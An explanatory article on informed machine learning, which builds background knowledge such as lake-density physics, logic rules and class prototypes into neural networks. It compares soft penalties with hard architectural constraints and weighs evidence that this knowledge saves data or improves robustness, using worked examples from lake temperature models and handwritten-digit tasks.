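# Informed machine learning: what background knowledge adds to neural networks

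## What informed machine learning is and what it promises

Informed machine learning trains a system on both examples and knowledge that people already hold in written form, such as a law of physics, a traffic rule or the output of a simulator. Ordinary machine learning relies on the examples. Researchers add the knowledge in the hope that the system will need fewer labelled examples, keep its outputs within known limits, and still work when conditions differ from those in its training data. Much of the work comes from science and engineering, where one more measurement may require a boat trip or a week in the laboratory, and where plenty of theory already exists.

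### What examples leave open

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Numbers go in (the pixels of a photograph, or the date, depth and air temperature at a lake). The network multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, bends the sums with a simple non-linear function, and repeats this through several layers until a prediction comes out. At first the weights are random and the predictions worthless. Training requires examples with a known right answer, the label. A loss function turns the gap between prediction and label into a single number, for instance the squared difference. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small nudge would lower the loss. The training program nudges all the weights that way and repeats the step thousands of times. With $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, it is searching for

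$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in F} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $F$, the hypothesis set, contains every function that some setting of the weights can produce.

The sum's weakness is that it covers only the $n$ examples. *Knowledge as Invariance* (Sagel, Sahu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. Anyone who has learned to count continues with 5. But the formula $k + c\,(k-1)(k-2)(k-3)(k-4)$ also produces these four terms for every value of $c$, and its fifth term, $5 + 24c$, can be any number. All of these formulas have zero loss, so preferring 5 requires an assumption from outside the data, called an inductive bias. Every learning method has one, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately.

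The same thing happens with real measurements. Karpatne, Watkins and colleagues (2017), in *Physics-guided Neural Networks (PGNN)*, trained networks to predict the water temperature at each depth of two American lakes. For Lake Mille Lacs in Minnesota on 2 October 2012, they had measurements from three depths, and two of their networks came close to all three. Below about 6 metres, where there were no measurements, one of the two predicted water that became less dense with depth. That profile is wrong because denser water sinks, but an error score computed at the three measured depths could not have revealed the mistake.

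### The definition and its three questions

The name comes from a survey by fourteen researchers at Fraunhofer, a German applied-research organisation. Von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, define the practice as "learning from a hybrid information source that consists of data and prior knowledge". The knowledge must come from an independent source, have a formal representation, and be explicitly built into the learning pipeline. Their working definition of knowledge is validated information about how things relate to one another.

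The conditions exclude the knowledge an engineer uses to label images or pick useful input variables, because it becomes part of the design and can't be identified afterwards. An earlier version of the survey by von Rueden and colleagues also excludes models that learn purely from simulated data, since they have only one source of information. The boundary is still unclear. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, are built on the assumption that a cat is a cat wherever it appears in the picture. The survey counts this as knowledge in the architecture, and by that standard much ordinary deep learning is slightly informed.

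The survey classifies methods by where their knowledge comes from, how it is represented and where it enters the learning process. The knowledge may be scientific, everyday knowledge of the world, or the experience of specialists. The survey distinguishes eight forms of representation: algebraic equations, differential equations, simulation results, spatial invariances (symmetries), logic rules, knowledge graphs, probabilistic relations and human feedback. Knowledge can enter through the training data, the hypothesis set, the learning algorithm or the final hypothesis, meaning the finished model and its output. Most of the surveyed papers use the hypothesis set or the learning algorithm. The most common aim overall was better performance. People who put knowledge into the training data mostly wanted to train on less data, and those who applied it to the finished model mostly wanted the model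 to conform to the rules.

The idea of informed machine learning is much older than the name. Weather forecasters have combined physical models with observations since the 1950s, a practice called data assimilation, which von Rueden and colleagues regard as a well-established variant of informed learning. Knowledge-based artificial neural networks followed in the 1990s. Their builders translated if-then rules into neurons and links, with positive weights for conditions and negative weights for negated ones. They added extra neurons for whatever the rules had missed, perturbed the weights slightly and trained the network on data. The 2019 survey gave this scattered work a common name. In 2025, Springer published *Informed Machine Learning*, a book of industrial and business applications edited by Schulz and Bauckhage.

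### One rule, four ways in

The lake makes a good specimen because its rule is short. Water density $\rho$ never falls with depth: $\rho(d_1) \le \rho(d_2)$ whenever $d_1 < d_2$. A second formula converts temperature $Y$, in degrees Celsius, into density, in kilograms per cubic metre:

$$\rho = 1000\left(1 - \frac{(Y+288.9414)\,(Y-3.9863)^2}{508929.2\,(Y+68.12963)}\right).$$

Water is densest near 4°C. Its density is 999.7 kg/m³ at 10°C and 998.2 kg/m³ at 20°C, so a prediction that puts 10°C water above 20°C water breaks the rule that denser water lies below lighter water. *Information fusion and machine learning for sensitivity analysis using physics knowledge* (2026) still uses this rule, and the same data from Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, to count physical violations.

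One way to add background knowledge is through the training data. Hydrologists use a simulator called the General Lake Model, which tracks heat and water layer by layer. Karpatne and colleagues gave a neural network the simulator's predicted temperature as an extra input, so that the network could learn to correct the simulator's mistakes. On test data from Mille Lacs, the root-mean-square error was 1.69°C for the simulator alone and 1.18°C for a plain network, and the combination did better than either. But the combined network's predictions still violated the density rule on about 72 per cent of time steps, compared with about 73 per cent for the plain network, even though the simulator's own predictions satisfy the rule almost perfectly.

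Putting the rule into the learning algorithm means changing the loss. The survey's general recipe adds up three terms with adjustable weights: the usual loss on labels, a term that discourages needlessly complicated functions, and a term that measures how badly the predictions violate the knowledge. For the lake, that last term is the average, over all dates and all neighbouring depths, of

$$\max\big(0,\; \hat\rho(d_i) - \hat\rho(d_{i+1})\big),$$

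which is zero wherever the predicted density $\hat\rho$ behaves and positive wherever it does not. No thermometer reading appears in it. The team could therefore evaluate it at 299,796 points in Mille Lacs without a temperature measurement, next to 3,000 with one. This is incomplete supervision: some examples have labels and the rest have none. The wider term, weak supervision, also covers labels that come only indirectly (the sum of two digits, say, instead of the digits). The error fell to 0.73°C and the violations to nearly zero. Lake Mendota was harder: 2.77°C for the simulator, 2.07°C for the plain network, 1.93°C with the simulator as input and 1.79°C with the penalty as well.

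To build the same rule into the hypothesis set, Daw, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Physics-Guided Architecture (PGA) of Neural Networks for Quantifying Uncertainty*, redesigned the network itself. It works its way down the lake, and at each depth it predicts only the increase in density since the depth above. The increase passes through a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the network adds the result to the density above. No setting of the weights can make density decrease, so functions with that fault have dropped out of $F$ altogether. A small further network then turns density into temperature. (The textbook formula will not do in this direction, because one density can belong to two temperatures, one on each side of 4°C.)

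The remaining place to apply knowledge is the final hypothesis. The network trains as usual, then a program converts each predicted profile to densities, counts the violations of the rule, and flags or discards the profiles that break it. Karpatne and colleagues got their 73 per cent this way. This option takes the least effort, but it does not improve the network itself.

### Penalties and guarantees

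The penalty in the loss is a soft constraint: it encourages compliance. The redesigned network has a hard constraint, which every output must satisfy. A small invented example shows the difference. Suppose a faulty string of sensors reports a density of 3 at the upper depth and 1 at the lower one, in kilograms per cubic metre above some reference, so that the readings themselves break the rule. Call the two predictions $a$ and $b$. With a squared penalty of weight $\lambda$, training minimises

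$$(a-3)^2 + (b-1)^2 + \lambda\,\max(0,\,a-b)^2 .$$

A projection, by contrast, takes the unconstrained answer and moves it to the nearest pair that obeys the rule.

| Method | Upper ($a$) | Lower ($b$) | Violation ($a-b$) | Squared misfit to the readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.33 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 10$ | 2.05 | 1.95 | 0.10 | 1.81 |
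| Projection | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

The violation under the penalty is $2/(1+2\lambda)$, which shrinks as the weight $\lambda$ grows but never reaches zero. Someone has to choose that weight, and von Rueden and colleagues list the choice among the method's open difficulties. A penalty proportional to the violation itself, like the one for the lake, eliminates the violation here at a weight of 2, but only for these two readings. Predictions on new inputs can still be out of order.

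A prediction can fit the readings less well and still be closer to the true densities. If the true densities were 1.5 and 2.5, the projection would cut the squared error from 4.5 to 0.5. For a rule of this simple shape, projection never moves a prediction further from the truth if the truth obeys the rule. If the sensors were right and the rule wrong, the projection would raise the error from 0 to 2. A soft constraint relies less on the rule being right than a hard constraint does.

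Daw and colleagues ran the comparison on real lakes. To get error bars, they used Monte Carlo dropout, running the trained network 100 times with random parts switched off and measuring the spread of the answers. At Lake Mendota, the plain network's individual runs broke the density rule 32 per cent of the time. Adding the penalty did not help (34 per cent), but building the rule into the architecture reduced the figure to 1 per cent. Karpatne had a near-zero result with a penalty, but also used a different network design and way of counting. Daw and colleagues' explanation is that a little randomness in the weights is enough to undo what the network learned from the penalty.

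The figure is 1 per cent rather than zero, probably because the guarantee covers the density inside the network, while the output is a temperature, and the network learns the last step from density to temperature. It is worth checking which quantity any such guarantee covers.

At Mendota, the rule made almost no difference to accuracy. Averaged over the 100 runs, the error was 1.63°C for the plain network, 1.62°C with the penalty and 1.63°C with the rule built in. At Falling Creek Reservoir in Virginia, the network with the built-in rule had an error of 1.88°C, against 2.27°C for the plain one. But it had also trained on density values computed from the measured temperatures, which the plain network had not, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the rule alone.

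### Three claims that could turn out false

Writers differ in how confidently they state the benefits of informed machine learning. The publisher of Schulz and Bauckhage's book states outright that it reduces the need for data and often gives smaller, more robust models. In the book's opening chapter, *Introduction and Overview*, Bauckhage, Schulz and von Rüden (2025) are more careful, writing that added knowledge "can help" when data are scarce, or help to ensure conformity with regulations and safety demands. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) are more careful still. Their paper, *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, came out of an October 2026 workshop of the CNRS, the French national research centre. It covers neurosymbolic models, in which a neural network recognises concepts and a logical component reasons with them, and it calls the saving in data a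 "research hypothesis".

The testable claim about data is that an informed model reaches a stated accuracy with fewer labelled examples than the same model without the knowledge. Testing this requires either comparing both models' error across a range of training-set sizes or finding the smallest training set with which each reaches a fixed target, because one accuracy score at one training size is not enough. *Data-driven Lake Water Quality Forecasting for Time Series with Missing Data* (2026) uses a fixed target for water clarity and finds that about 176 training samples per lake, on average, bring its models within 5 per cent of the accuracy they reach with the full record.

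The lake studies contain such curves, but their results conflict. Daw and colleagues found that the network with the built-in rule did better at every training size they tried. Karpatne and colleagues cut their training set from 3,000 examples to 800 and found that the penalty helped most at around 1,250 to 1,500. At 800 it no longer improved on the simulator input alone, although one would expect knowledge to help most when data are scarcest. Karpatne's team had also calibrated the simulator on 3,000 labelled observations, and they mention no recalibration for the smaller sets. The "800-example" network may therefore have benefited from labels that the plain network never had, and a fair comparison would count those labels too.

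Compliance is the easiest of the claims to refute, at least in its strong form, compliance by design. This means that the system cannot produce a forbidden output, whatever the input, so a single counterexample refutes it. The weak form, that violations become rarer, can be tested by comparing the violation rate on new inputs with the baseline's (the baseline is the model without the added knowledge, or the best existing method). Accuracy has to be reported alongside either form, because a model can follow the rules and still predict badly. For example, a model that predicts 10°C at every depth on every day never breaks the density rule. Neurosymbolic models have a subtler version of this problem, called the reasoning shortcut, where the model gives the right answers and satisfies the rules but has learned the wrong concepts. A tough baseline for compliance would be the plain network with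 a projection attached to its output, since that also complies perfectly and takes an afternoon to build.

Marra and colleagues make the same distinction between encouraging compliance and enforcing it, and note that enforcement guarantees only that the model satisfies the formal specification. A proof about the model cannot show whether the specification captures what its author wanted. Enforcement can also require a lot of computation. Checking an inequality between two depths takes almost none, but exact reasoning over many interacting logical rules can become intractable.

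Another promised benefit is robustness, meaning that added knowledge makes a model's error grow less under a distribution shift. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it is used on, and data from the new distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Sagel and colleagues repeat a well-known example: a network that has seen cows on grass and camels on sand may sort the animals by the colour of the ground, and so mistake a cow on a beach for a camel. Testing for robustness requires data from conditions that really differ, preferably chosen before anyone sees the results. It also requires scores from both sides of the shift, since a model that is somewhat better everywhere has not shown any special robustness. The two lake studies kept training and test periods apart in time, which is good practice, but they did not test robustness in this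 way because they tested each model on the lake it had trained on.

Marra and colleagues do find encouraging results elsewhere. Neurosymbolic systems have generalized from short additions to longer ones, and from Tower of Hanoi puzzles with few disks to puzzles with more. In those puzzles, though, the rules stay exactly true at any size. They argue that the benefit depends on the encoded knowledge remaining valid in the new setting, and that wrong or overly strict constraints can make a model worse. The lake formula would fairly soon stop being valid, because it computes density from temperature alone. Salt also makes water denser, so in a lake with a salty bottom layer, warm water can lie stably beneath cooler water. A network with the freshwater rule built in could not predict this. Sagel and colleagues object, more basically, that somebody must foresee the change and write it down in a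 form a machine can use. They would rather develop models that learn such regularities themselves.

All three comparisons depend on the baseline model. In *How Does Knowledge Injection Help in Informed Machine Learning?*, von Rueden, Garcke and Bauckhage (2023) propose scoring accuracy, robustness and conformity separately, each over a range of training sizes, so that at least a gain in one is not mistaken for a gain in another. Baselines also become outdated. Karpatne's plain network had three layers of twelve neurons. In *LakeFM*, Neog, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) present a general-purpose forecasting model for many lakes at once. Its accuracy matches or often beats that of existing time-series models, and they describe its predictions as physically plausible. It is unclear whether a density penalty would still add anything to a model like that, and the 2017 results are not enough to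 tell.

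## A controlled test with toy data: when added knowledge helps

An artificial problem lets researchers choose how accurate the knowledge is and how far the test conditions lie from the training data, which they cannot do with real lakes. Von Rueden and colleagues built such a problem for their 2023 paper on knowledge injection, in which they score accuracy, robustness and conformity separately. They measure accuracy on new data of the same kind as the training data (in-distribution) and robustness as accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) data.

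### One number for a learning curve

For each of these scores they train models on sets of different sizes and plot the score $p$ against the number of training examples $n$. The area under this learning curve is their summary of it, which they call Performance-by-Data AUC:

$$PD = \frac{1}{p_{\max}\,(n_{\max}-n_{\min})}\int_{n_{\min}}^{n_{\max}} p(n)\,dn .$$

The division keeps the result between 0 and 1. The benefit of the knowledge is the informed model's area minus the plain model's. Here are two invented curves:

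| Training examples | Plain model | Informed model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 70% |
| 50 | 70% | 80% |
| 100 | 80% | 85% |
| 300 | 90% | 90% |

Joining the points with straight lines gives the plain model an area of 40 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.75 + 200 × 0.85 = 231.5. Dividing by the width of 290 gives 0.798. The informed model's area is 246.25, which gives 0.849, so the knowledge adds about 5 percentage points on average across all sizes. Von Rueden and colleagues also report what the average doesn't show, namely the gain at the smallest size (20 points here), the gain at the largest (none here), and the saving in data for a fixed score (here, 50 examples instead of 100 to reach 80 per cent).

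Researchers who report the area still have to choose the range of training sizes. If both invented curves stayed at 90 per cent up to 3,000 examples, the benefit would shrink from 5 points to half a point, even though the knowledge would be just as useful to someone with 50 examples. A logarithmic axis, which gives small training sets more room, would instead raise the benefit from 5 points to about 9. Areas from two studies are comparable only if the ranges and axes match.

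### Three clouds of points

The toy task is to sort points on a plane into three classes. Each class forms a cloud of 96 points, for a total of 288. The knowledge consists of class prototypes, just as the official drawing of a traffic sign is a prototype for photographs of that sign. Von Rueden and colleagues represent the prototypes as labelled points as well, in tighter clouds than the data because knowledge is more concise. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test data come from another set of clouds.

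They kept the training clouds fixed and shifted the prototypes and the OOD clouds sideways by up to 3.5 units, in steps of 0.25. For every combination of positions, they trained a small network (one hidden layer of 100 neurons) at six training sizes from 10 to 300 points, and repeated each run ten times with freshly drawn points. The baseline network was trained only on the data. The informed networks also used the prototypes, in one of two ways. Concurrent training mixes the prototypes with the training data, while informed pre-training trains the network first on the prototypes and then on the data.

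The experiment was meant to test two conjectures. Both start from the idea that a piece of knowledge is a function $f_K$, the prediction someone would make from the knowledge alone. Behind the training data lies another function, $f_D$, which nobody knows. A network that learns only from the knowledge makes some error because its training is imperfect and some because its design is limited. The rest of its error comes from the gap between $f_K$ and $f_D$. From this von Rueden and colleagues conjecture that knowledge improves in-distribution accuracy more, the closer it is to the training data. For shifted data they compare the error of a knowledge-based model with that of a data-based one:

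$$R_{\text{ood}}(\hat f_K) - R_{\text{ood}}(\hat f_D) \;\propto\; C + |d_{K\text{-ood}}| - |d_{D\text{-ood}}| ,$$

where $C$ collects the training and design errors and each $d$ is a distance. A negative difference favours the knowledge. Their conjecture for robustness is therefore that knowledge helps most when it lies close to the OOD data and the training data lie far away.

The results, plotted as heat maps, have the predicted pattern under both methods. In-distribution accuracy improved most where the prototypes were near the training clouds. OOD accuracy improved most where the prototypes were far from the training clouds and close to the OOD clouds. A regression version of the problem gave similar results.

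The paper says that this confirms its "distance theorems", but they are conjectures without proofs, and the test was easy to pass. The prototypes are labelled points, and the network trains on them as it would on any others. Putting them on top of the OOD clouds effectively gives the network labelled examples from the test distribution, which is almost certain to help. A useful control would have been the same number of ordinary labelled points in the same place. If those had helped as much, the experiment would have shown the value of relevant data rather than of knowledge in particular. The conformity score has the same weakness, because it is accuracy on the prototype points, and only the informed networks had trained on those.

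The experiment also measures a different distance from the theory, which compares functions, whereas the experiment moves clouds of points around a plane. Two clouds can be far apart and still follow the same function. The density rule for lakes, for instance, holds at every depth, so it isn't near one part of the data and far from another. Dai, Pedrycz and colleagues (2026) treat this as the general case, describing data as precise and local, and knowledge as global and more abstract. They propose supplying knowledge as "landmarks", which resemble prototypes but represent whole regions instead of exact points.

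The second conjecture still has some practical use. Someone who wants a robust model should look for knowledge about conditions that the training data don't cover. But we can't use the conjecture to predict how large the gain will be, because we would need to know the distance to data that nobody has collected yet.

### How many labels knowledge can replace

If knowledge acts like extra data, it should be possible to calculate how many labelled examples it can replace. In *Informed Learning by Wide Neural Networks*, Yang and Ren (2022) derive an answer for knowledge added through the loss. Their loss gives weight $1-\lambda$ to $n$ labelled examples and weight $\lambda$ to the knowledge, which is applied to $u$ unlabelled examples. Near a labelled example, the network's output is a compromise between the label and the knowledge, which is useful if the labels are noisy. Where no label is nearby,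 the output follows the knowledge alone, even if the knowledge is wrong.

Let $Q_K$ be the error that remains after learning perfectly from the knowledge alone, and $Q_R$ the error that remains after learning perfectly from the labels with the knowledge smoothing out their noise. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, Yang and Ren prove that the network's error is at most

$$(1-\lambda)\,Q_R + \lambda\, Q_K + \sqrt{\frac{1-\lambda}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{u}}} .$$

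Unlabelled examples are usually cheap, so suppose that $u$ is large enough to ignore the last fraction. Suppose also that the target error is $\tau$ and that the knowledge alone misses it. The largest weight that keeps the contribution of the knowledge, $\lambda Q_K$, within the target is $\lambda = \tau/Q_K$. The square root then falls to $\tau$ once the number of labels reaches

$$n \approx \frac{1}{\tau^4}\left(1-\frac{\tau}{Q_K}\right)^2 .$$

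Without knowledge, the bracket equals 1. Knowledge whose error is twice the target cuts the number of labels needed to a quarter, but if its error is ten times the target, the number falls only to 81 per cent. If $Q_K$ is below the target, no labels are needed. If the knowledge and the labels are both too poor (when $\tau/Q_K + \tau/Q_R$ is less than 1), no amount of data guarantees reaching the target.

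These fractions compare upper bounds whose constants are unknown, so they are more useful for showing the trend than for planning exact amounts. The proof also makes severe assumptions. It divides the input space into small regions of size $\phi$ and requires a network whose width grows like $\phi^{-(11b+4)}$, where $b$ is the number of inputs. With two inputs and $\phi = 0.1$, that factor alone is $10^{26}$. Yang and Ren acknowledge that much narrower networks are enough in practice.

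The proof also requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere, as squared error does. A penalty that is zero wherever the rule holds, like the one for the lakes, does not meet this requirement, yet Yang and Ren's own experiment uses one. The task was to learn a wavy bowl-shaped function, given upper and lower bounds on its value. The bounds helped most when labels were few or noisy, and narrower bounds gave lower error. Zhang, Liu and Ou Yang, in *Training neural networks with classification rules for incorporating domain knowledge*, report that on three real data sets a rule-based penalty also helped particularly when training data were limited.

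The theory does not cover the use of added knowledge under distribution shift, because it assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. $Q_K$ is also hard to calculate when labels are scarce, because the calculation requires the true answers.

### Putting a price on a single rule

A model often receives several rules at once, and the gains from them do not simply add up. Yang and Ren (2020), in *A Quantitative Perspective on Values of Domain Knowledge for Machine Learning*, share out the credit with the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among players. Suppose the rules arrive one at a time. The Shapley value of a rule is the rise in accuracy when it arrives, averaged over every possible order of arrival:

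$$\varphi(K_i) = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \Big[V(\text{earlier rules and } K_i) - V(\text{earlier rules})\Big],$$

where $N$ is the number of rules and $V$ is the gain over the model with none. The values always add up to the total gain, two interchangeable rules get the same value, and a rule that never changes anything gets zero.

Yang and Ren tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with labels for 100 images and none for the other 59,900 training images. One rule states that every image shows exactly one digit. The other two give, for each unlabelled image, the answer to a yes-or-no question: is the digit between 0 and 3, and is it between 0 and 6? The penalty for each rule is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the rule being true. Accuracy was 83.7 per cent without rules and 97.8 per cent with all three. The accuracies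 that Yang and Ren list for all eight combinations give the following gains, in percentage points:

| Rule | Gain when added alone | Gain when added last | Shapley value | Shapley value with 10% of the 0–6 answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one digit | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Between 0 and 3? | 8.5 | 0.9 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Between 0 and 6? | 12.8 | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.7 |

The gains from adding each rule alone sum to 24.9 points, but adding all the rules together gains only 14.0, because they overlap and each can partly replace the others. The overlap also explains the last column, where Yang and Ren corrupted a tenth of the 0–6 answers. That rule lost 1.3 points of value, and the other two gained a little because there was more room for them to improve the result. Even the corrupted rule was worth more than the accurate 0–3 rule.

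The 0–6 question helps more than the 0–3 question, which is slightly surprising. The 0–3 question splits the ten digits more evenly, four against six, so its answer carries more information. Perhaps the 0–6 question helps more because, unlike the 0–3 question, it separates 4 from 9, which are easy to confuse.

These two rules may not count as background knowledge, because somebody has to answer each question for 59,900 separate images, which makes the answers coarse labels. The only general rule of the three, that an image shows one digit, contributed the least. The method also takes a lot of computation. Three rules require eight trained models, and twenty would require more than a million. For larger sets of rules, Yang and Ren suggest estimating the average from a random sample of orders.

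A Shapley value holds only for one network and one amount of data. Xu, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Worth of knowledge in deep learning*, therefore varied the amount of training data and the range over which the model had to make estimates. Their measure, rule importance, is similar to a Shapley value and shows how a rule or combination of rules affects predictive accuracy. They found that rules and data can depend on, reinforce or replace each other.

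According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese researchers hope to create ‘real AI scientists’ through ‘informed machine learning’*, general rules became more important than local ones as the team added data. A likely reason is that enough measurements can replace a rule about one region, whereas an equation that holds everywhere still constrains predictions where there are no measurements. This is less encouraging for biology and chemistry, which often lack such equations. Chen also told the newspaper that current models tend to struggle or fail when given many rules.

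### Rules the network has already learned

A network may also have picked up a rule from its data, in which case supplying it again adds nothing. Sarkar and Paul (2026), in *Pricing Symbolic Rules by What GNNs Leave Unlearned*, turn this into a definition of value. They study graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds and repeatedly update the numbers for each atom from those of its neighbours. If $Y$ is the label, $S$ the rule's output (the number of rings in a molecule, say) and $T$ the trained network's internal summary of the molecule, the rule is worth

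$$I(Y;S\mid T),$$

the information that $S$ gives about $Y$ to someone who already has $T$. It is the most that adding the rule to the finished network could reduce the loss.

Sarkar and Paul find that the usual argument for adding rules to these networks is a poor guide. The argument is that the networks provably cannot count rings and many other structures in general. This limitation did not matter on the seven standard data sets they checked, because after two rounds of updates the network could in principle tell apart all the graphs on which any of the six rules they tested differed.

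They then tried various rules on ZINC, a set of 12,000 molecules. The label is a calculated measure of how oily a molecule is, minus a penalty of $\max(0, \ell - 6)$, where $\ell$ is the number of atoms in its largest ring. Adding counts of bond types did not help because the network had already learned most of this information from the atoms. Adding ring counts, which both types of network had learned poorly, cut the error by 27 per cent in one and 32 per cent in the other. One network had learned triangle counts even less well, but adding them did not help, presumably because the penalty ignores rings that small.

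Sarkar and Paul also used the definition to search for useful rules. They trained networks on half of the molecules, recorded the errors on the other half, and looked for the statistic that best explained those errors. From a library of about 300 ring statistics, the search picked exactly $\max(0, \ell - 6)$ in three independent runs. Adding the selected rules reduced the average error from 0.191 to 0.120, compared with 0.131 for the ring counts an expert would choose. ZINC suits this method unusually well, since its label contains a formula that was also in the library. In two earlier runs with one of the network types, eight statistics picked at random did slightly better than the chosen ones. On five data sets that Sarkar and Paul had set aside, the discovered rules improved results significantly on one and made no significant difference on the other four.

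Sarkar and Paul had less success with distribution shift. Nothing they measured on ordinary data, including how well the network had learned a rule, predicted how much the rule would help or hurt after the shift. When the test molecules had unfamiliar skeletons, or the test graphs were larger than the training graphs, the standard rules helped more than usual on four of six data sets but made the loss much worse on a fifth, a set of social networks. Some of the gains may only reflect that the plain networks were extremely overconfident on large graphs.

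## Reading digits when only their sum is labelled

Handwritten digits make a good test for logical rules, because the rules are short and anyone can check the answers. The simplest rule is that every image shows exactly one digit. Using this rule with 100 labelled images, Yang and Ren gained 3.5 points of accuracy, while another team gained 20. With the rule of addition, a network can learn to read digits from pairs of images labelled only with their sum.

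### Every image shows one digit

A digit classifier has ten outputs. Read each one as the probability that a statement such as "this is a 7" is true, and treat the ten statements as independent. The outputs then give a probability to every combination of true and false statements, including those in which the image shows two digits or none. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, add up the probabilities of the combinations that obey the rule and take the negative logarithm. They call the result the semantic loss. For the one-digit rule with $n$ classes it is

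$$L = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-p_j).$$

With three classes and outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the probability that only the first statement is true is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504. For the second it is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054, and for the third 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024. The total is 0.582, and the loss is about 0.54. Raising the first output slightly would lower the loss, and raising either of the others would increase it, so training makes the network more confident in the class that already has the highest output. With outputs of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 the loss falls to 0.20, and with 1, 0 and 0 it is zero.

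It is also zero at 0, 1 and 0, because the rule doesn't specify which class is right, so the network has to learn that from the labelled images. The unlabelled images help because the network must also assign each of them clearly to one class, which tends to move the boundary between two classes away from regions with many images.

Xu and colleagues listed requirements for such a loss, for instance that a stricter rule never has a lower loss, and proved that only this formula meets them all, up to a constant factor. As a result, two ways of writing the same rule always have the same loss. This is not true of fuzzy logic, which replaces "and" and "or" with arithmetic on degrees of truth. When Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy versions of the one-digit rule, one gave a constant and the other varied by less than 0.01, so neither was useful for training.

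Their main experiment used MNIST and a fully connected network, with labels for 100 or 1,000 images and none for the rest. They repeated it on Fashion-MNIST, a harder collection with pictures of clothes instead of digits. Yang, Lee and Park (2022), in *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators*, later ran the semantic loss again on both collections and got much lower accuracy:

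| Data | Labels | Plain network (%) | Semantic loss, original (%) | Semantic loss, rerun (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 78.5 | 98.4 | 85.3 |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 94.3 | 98.8 | 95.8 |
| MNIST | all | 99.3 | 99.4 | 98.8 |
| Fashion | 100 | 69.5 | 86.7 | 70.0 |
| Fashion | 500 | 78.1 | 89.5 | 78.3 |
| Fashion | 1,000 | 80.9 | 89.7 | 80.6 |
| Fashion | all | 89.9 | 89.8 | 87.3 |

Yang and colleagues do not explain the gap. They used the same layer sizes as Xu and colleagues but trained the network differently. Xu and colleagues added random noise to every pixel, normalised the signals between layers, tuned the weight of the semantic loss, and trained for 20 passes through the data in batches of 10. Yang and colleagues made 50,000 updates with batches of 32, and mention no pixel noise. Their network also did worse when it had every label, where the semantic loss makes almost no difference.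 This suggests that the gap came from how they trained the network rather than from the rule.

In the Fashion results with up to 1,000 labels, the rerun *with* the semantic loss is within about half a point of the original network *without* it, so the rule may have contributed almost nothing. Xu and colleagues warn that their method is sensitive to the quality of the underlying model. The 20-point gain seems to depend on one well-tuned training procedure, and an ordinary user may get something closer to Yang and Ren's 3.5 points.

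It is also doubtful how much of the gain came from logic. Xu and colleagues reached 96.3 per cent with 100 labels by penalising the network's uncertainty (its entropy), without any logical rule. So penalising uncertainty can produce about 18 of the 20 points. The softmax, the last step of a standard classifier, also already forces the ten probabilities to add up to 1.

This objection is weaker for rules with more content. In another of their experiments, a network was trained, with every example labelled, to mark the shortest path between two points on a four-by-four grid with some of the connections missing. Adding the semantic loss raised the share of outputs that formed a path between the right points from 7 to 70 per cent. Entirely correct answers rose from 5.6 to 28.5 per cent, although accuracy on individual connections fell slightly, from 85.9 to 83.1 per cent. On a task of ranking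 four kinds of sushi by a person's taste, valid rankings rose from 3 to 55 per cent. The semantic loss is a soft constraint, and the trained network doesn't use the rule when it predicts, so it can still produce invalid outputs, as it did for 30 per cent of the paths.

### From a sum back to two digits

In the addition task, each training example consists of two images of digits and the sum of those digits. Manhaeve and colleagues introduced the task in 2018 together with DeepProbLog, a programming language that connects neural networks to logic programs. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a system turns a sum into a training signal for single digits.

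First, the network reads each image separately and gives ten probabilities for each, $p(a)$ for the first image and $q(b)$ for the second. The logic program then finds every pair of digits that adds up to the label $y$, multiplies the two probabilities in each pair, and adds the products:

$$P(y) = \sum_{a+b=y} p(a)\,q(b).$$

The loss is $-\log P(y)$. Every step is ordinary arithmetic, so calculus can carry the gradient back through the sum to the network. If $z_a$ is the network's raw score for digit $a$ in the first image, before the softmax turns scores into probabilities, then

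$$\frac{\partial \log P(y)}{\partial z_a} = \frac{p(a)\,q(y-a)}{P(y)} - p(a).$$

The fraction is the probability that the first digit is $a$ given the sum. Training therefore moves each predicted probability towards the corresponding probability given the sum.

Suppose the labelled sum is 8. The network gives the first image probabilities of 0.5 for 3, 0.4 for 5 and 0.1 for 8, and the second image 0.8 for 5 and 0.2 for 3. Two pairs fit the sum, 3 + 5 with probability 0.40 and 5 + 3 with probability 0.08, which total 0.48. Given the sum, the first image is a 3 with probability 0.40/0.48 = 0.83, a 5 with probability 0.08/0.48 = 0.17, and an 8 with probability 0. Training uses these probabilities as the label for the first image. The training signal is 0.83 − 0.50 = +0.33 for the score of 3, 0.17 − 0.40 = −0.23 for the score of 5, and 0 − 0.10 = −0.10 for the score of 8.

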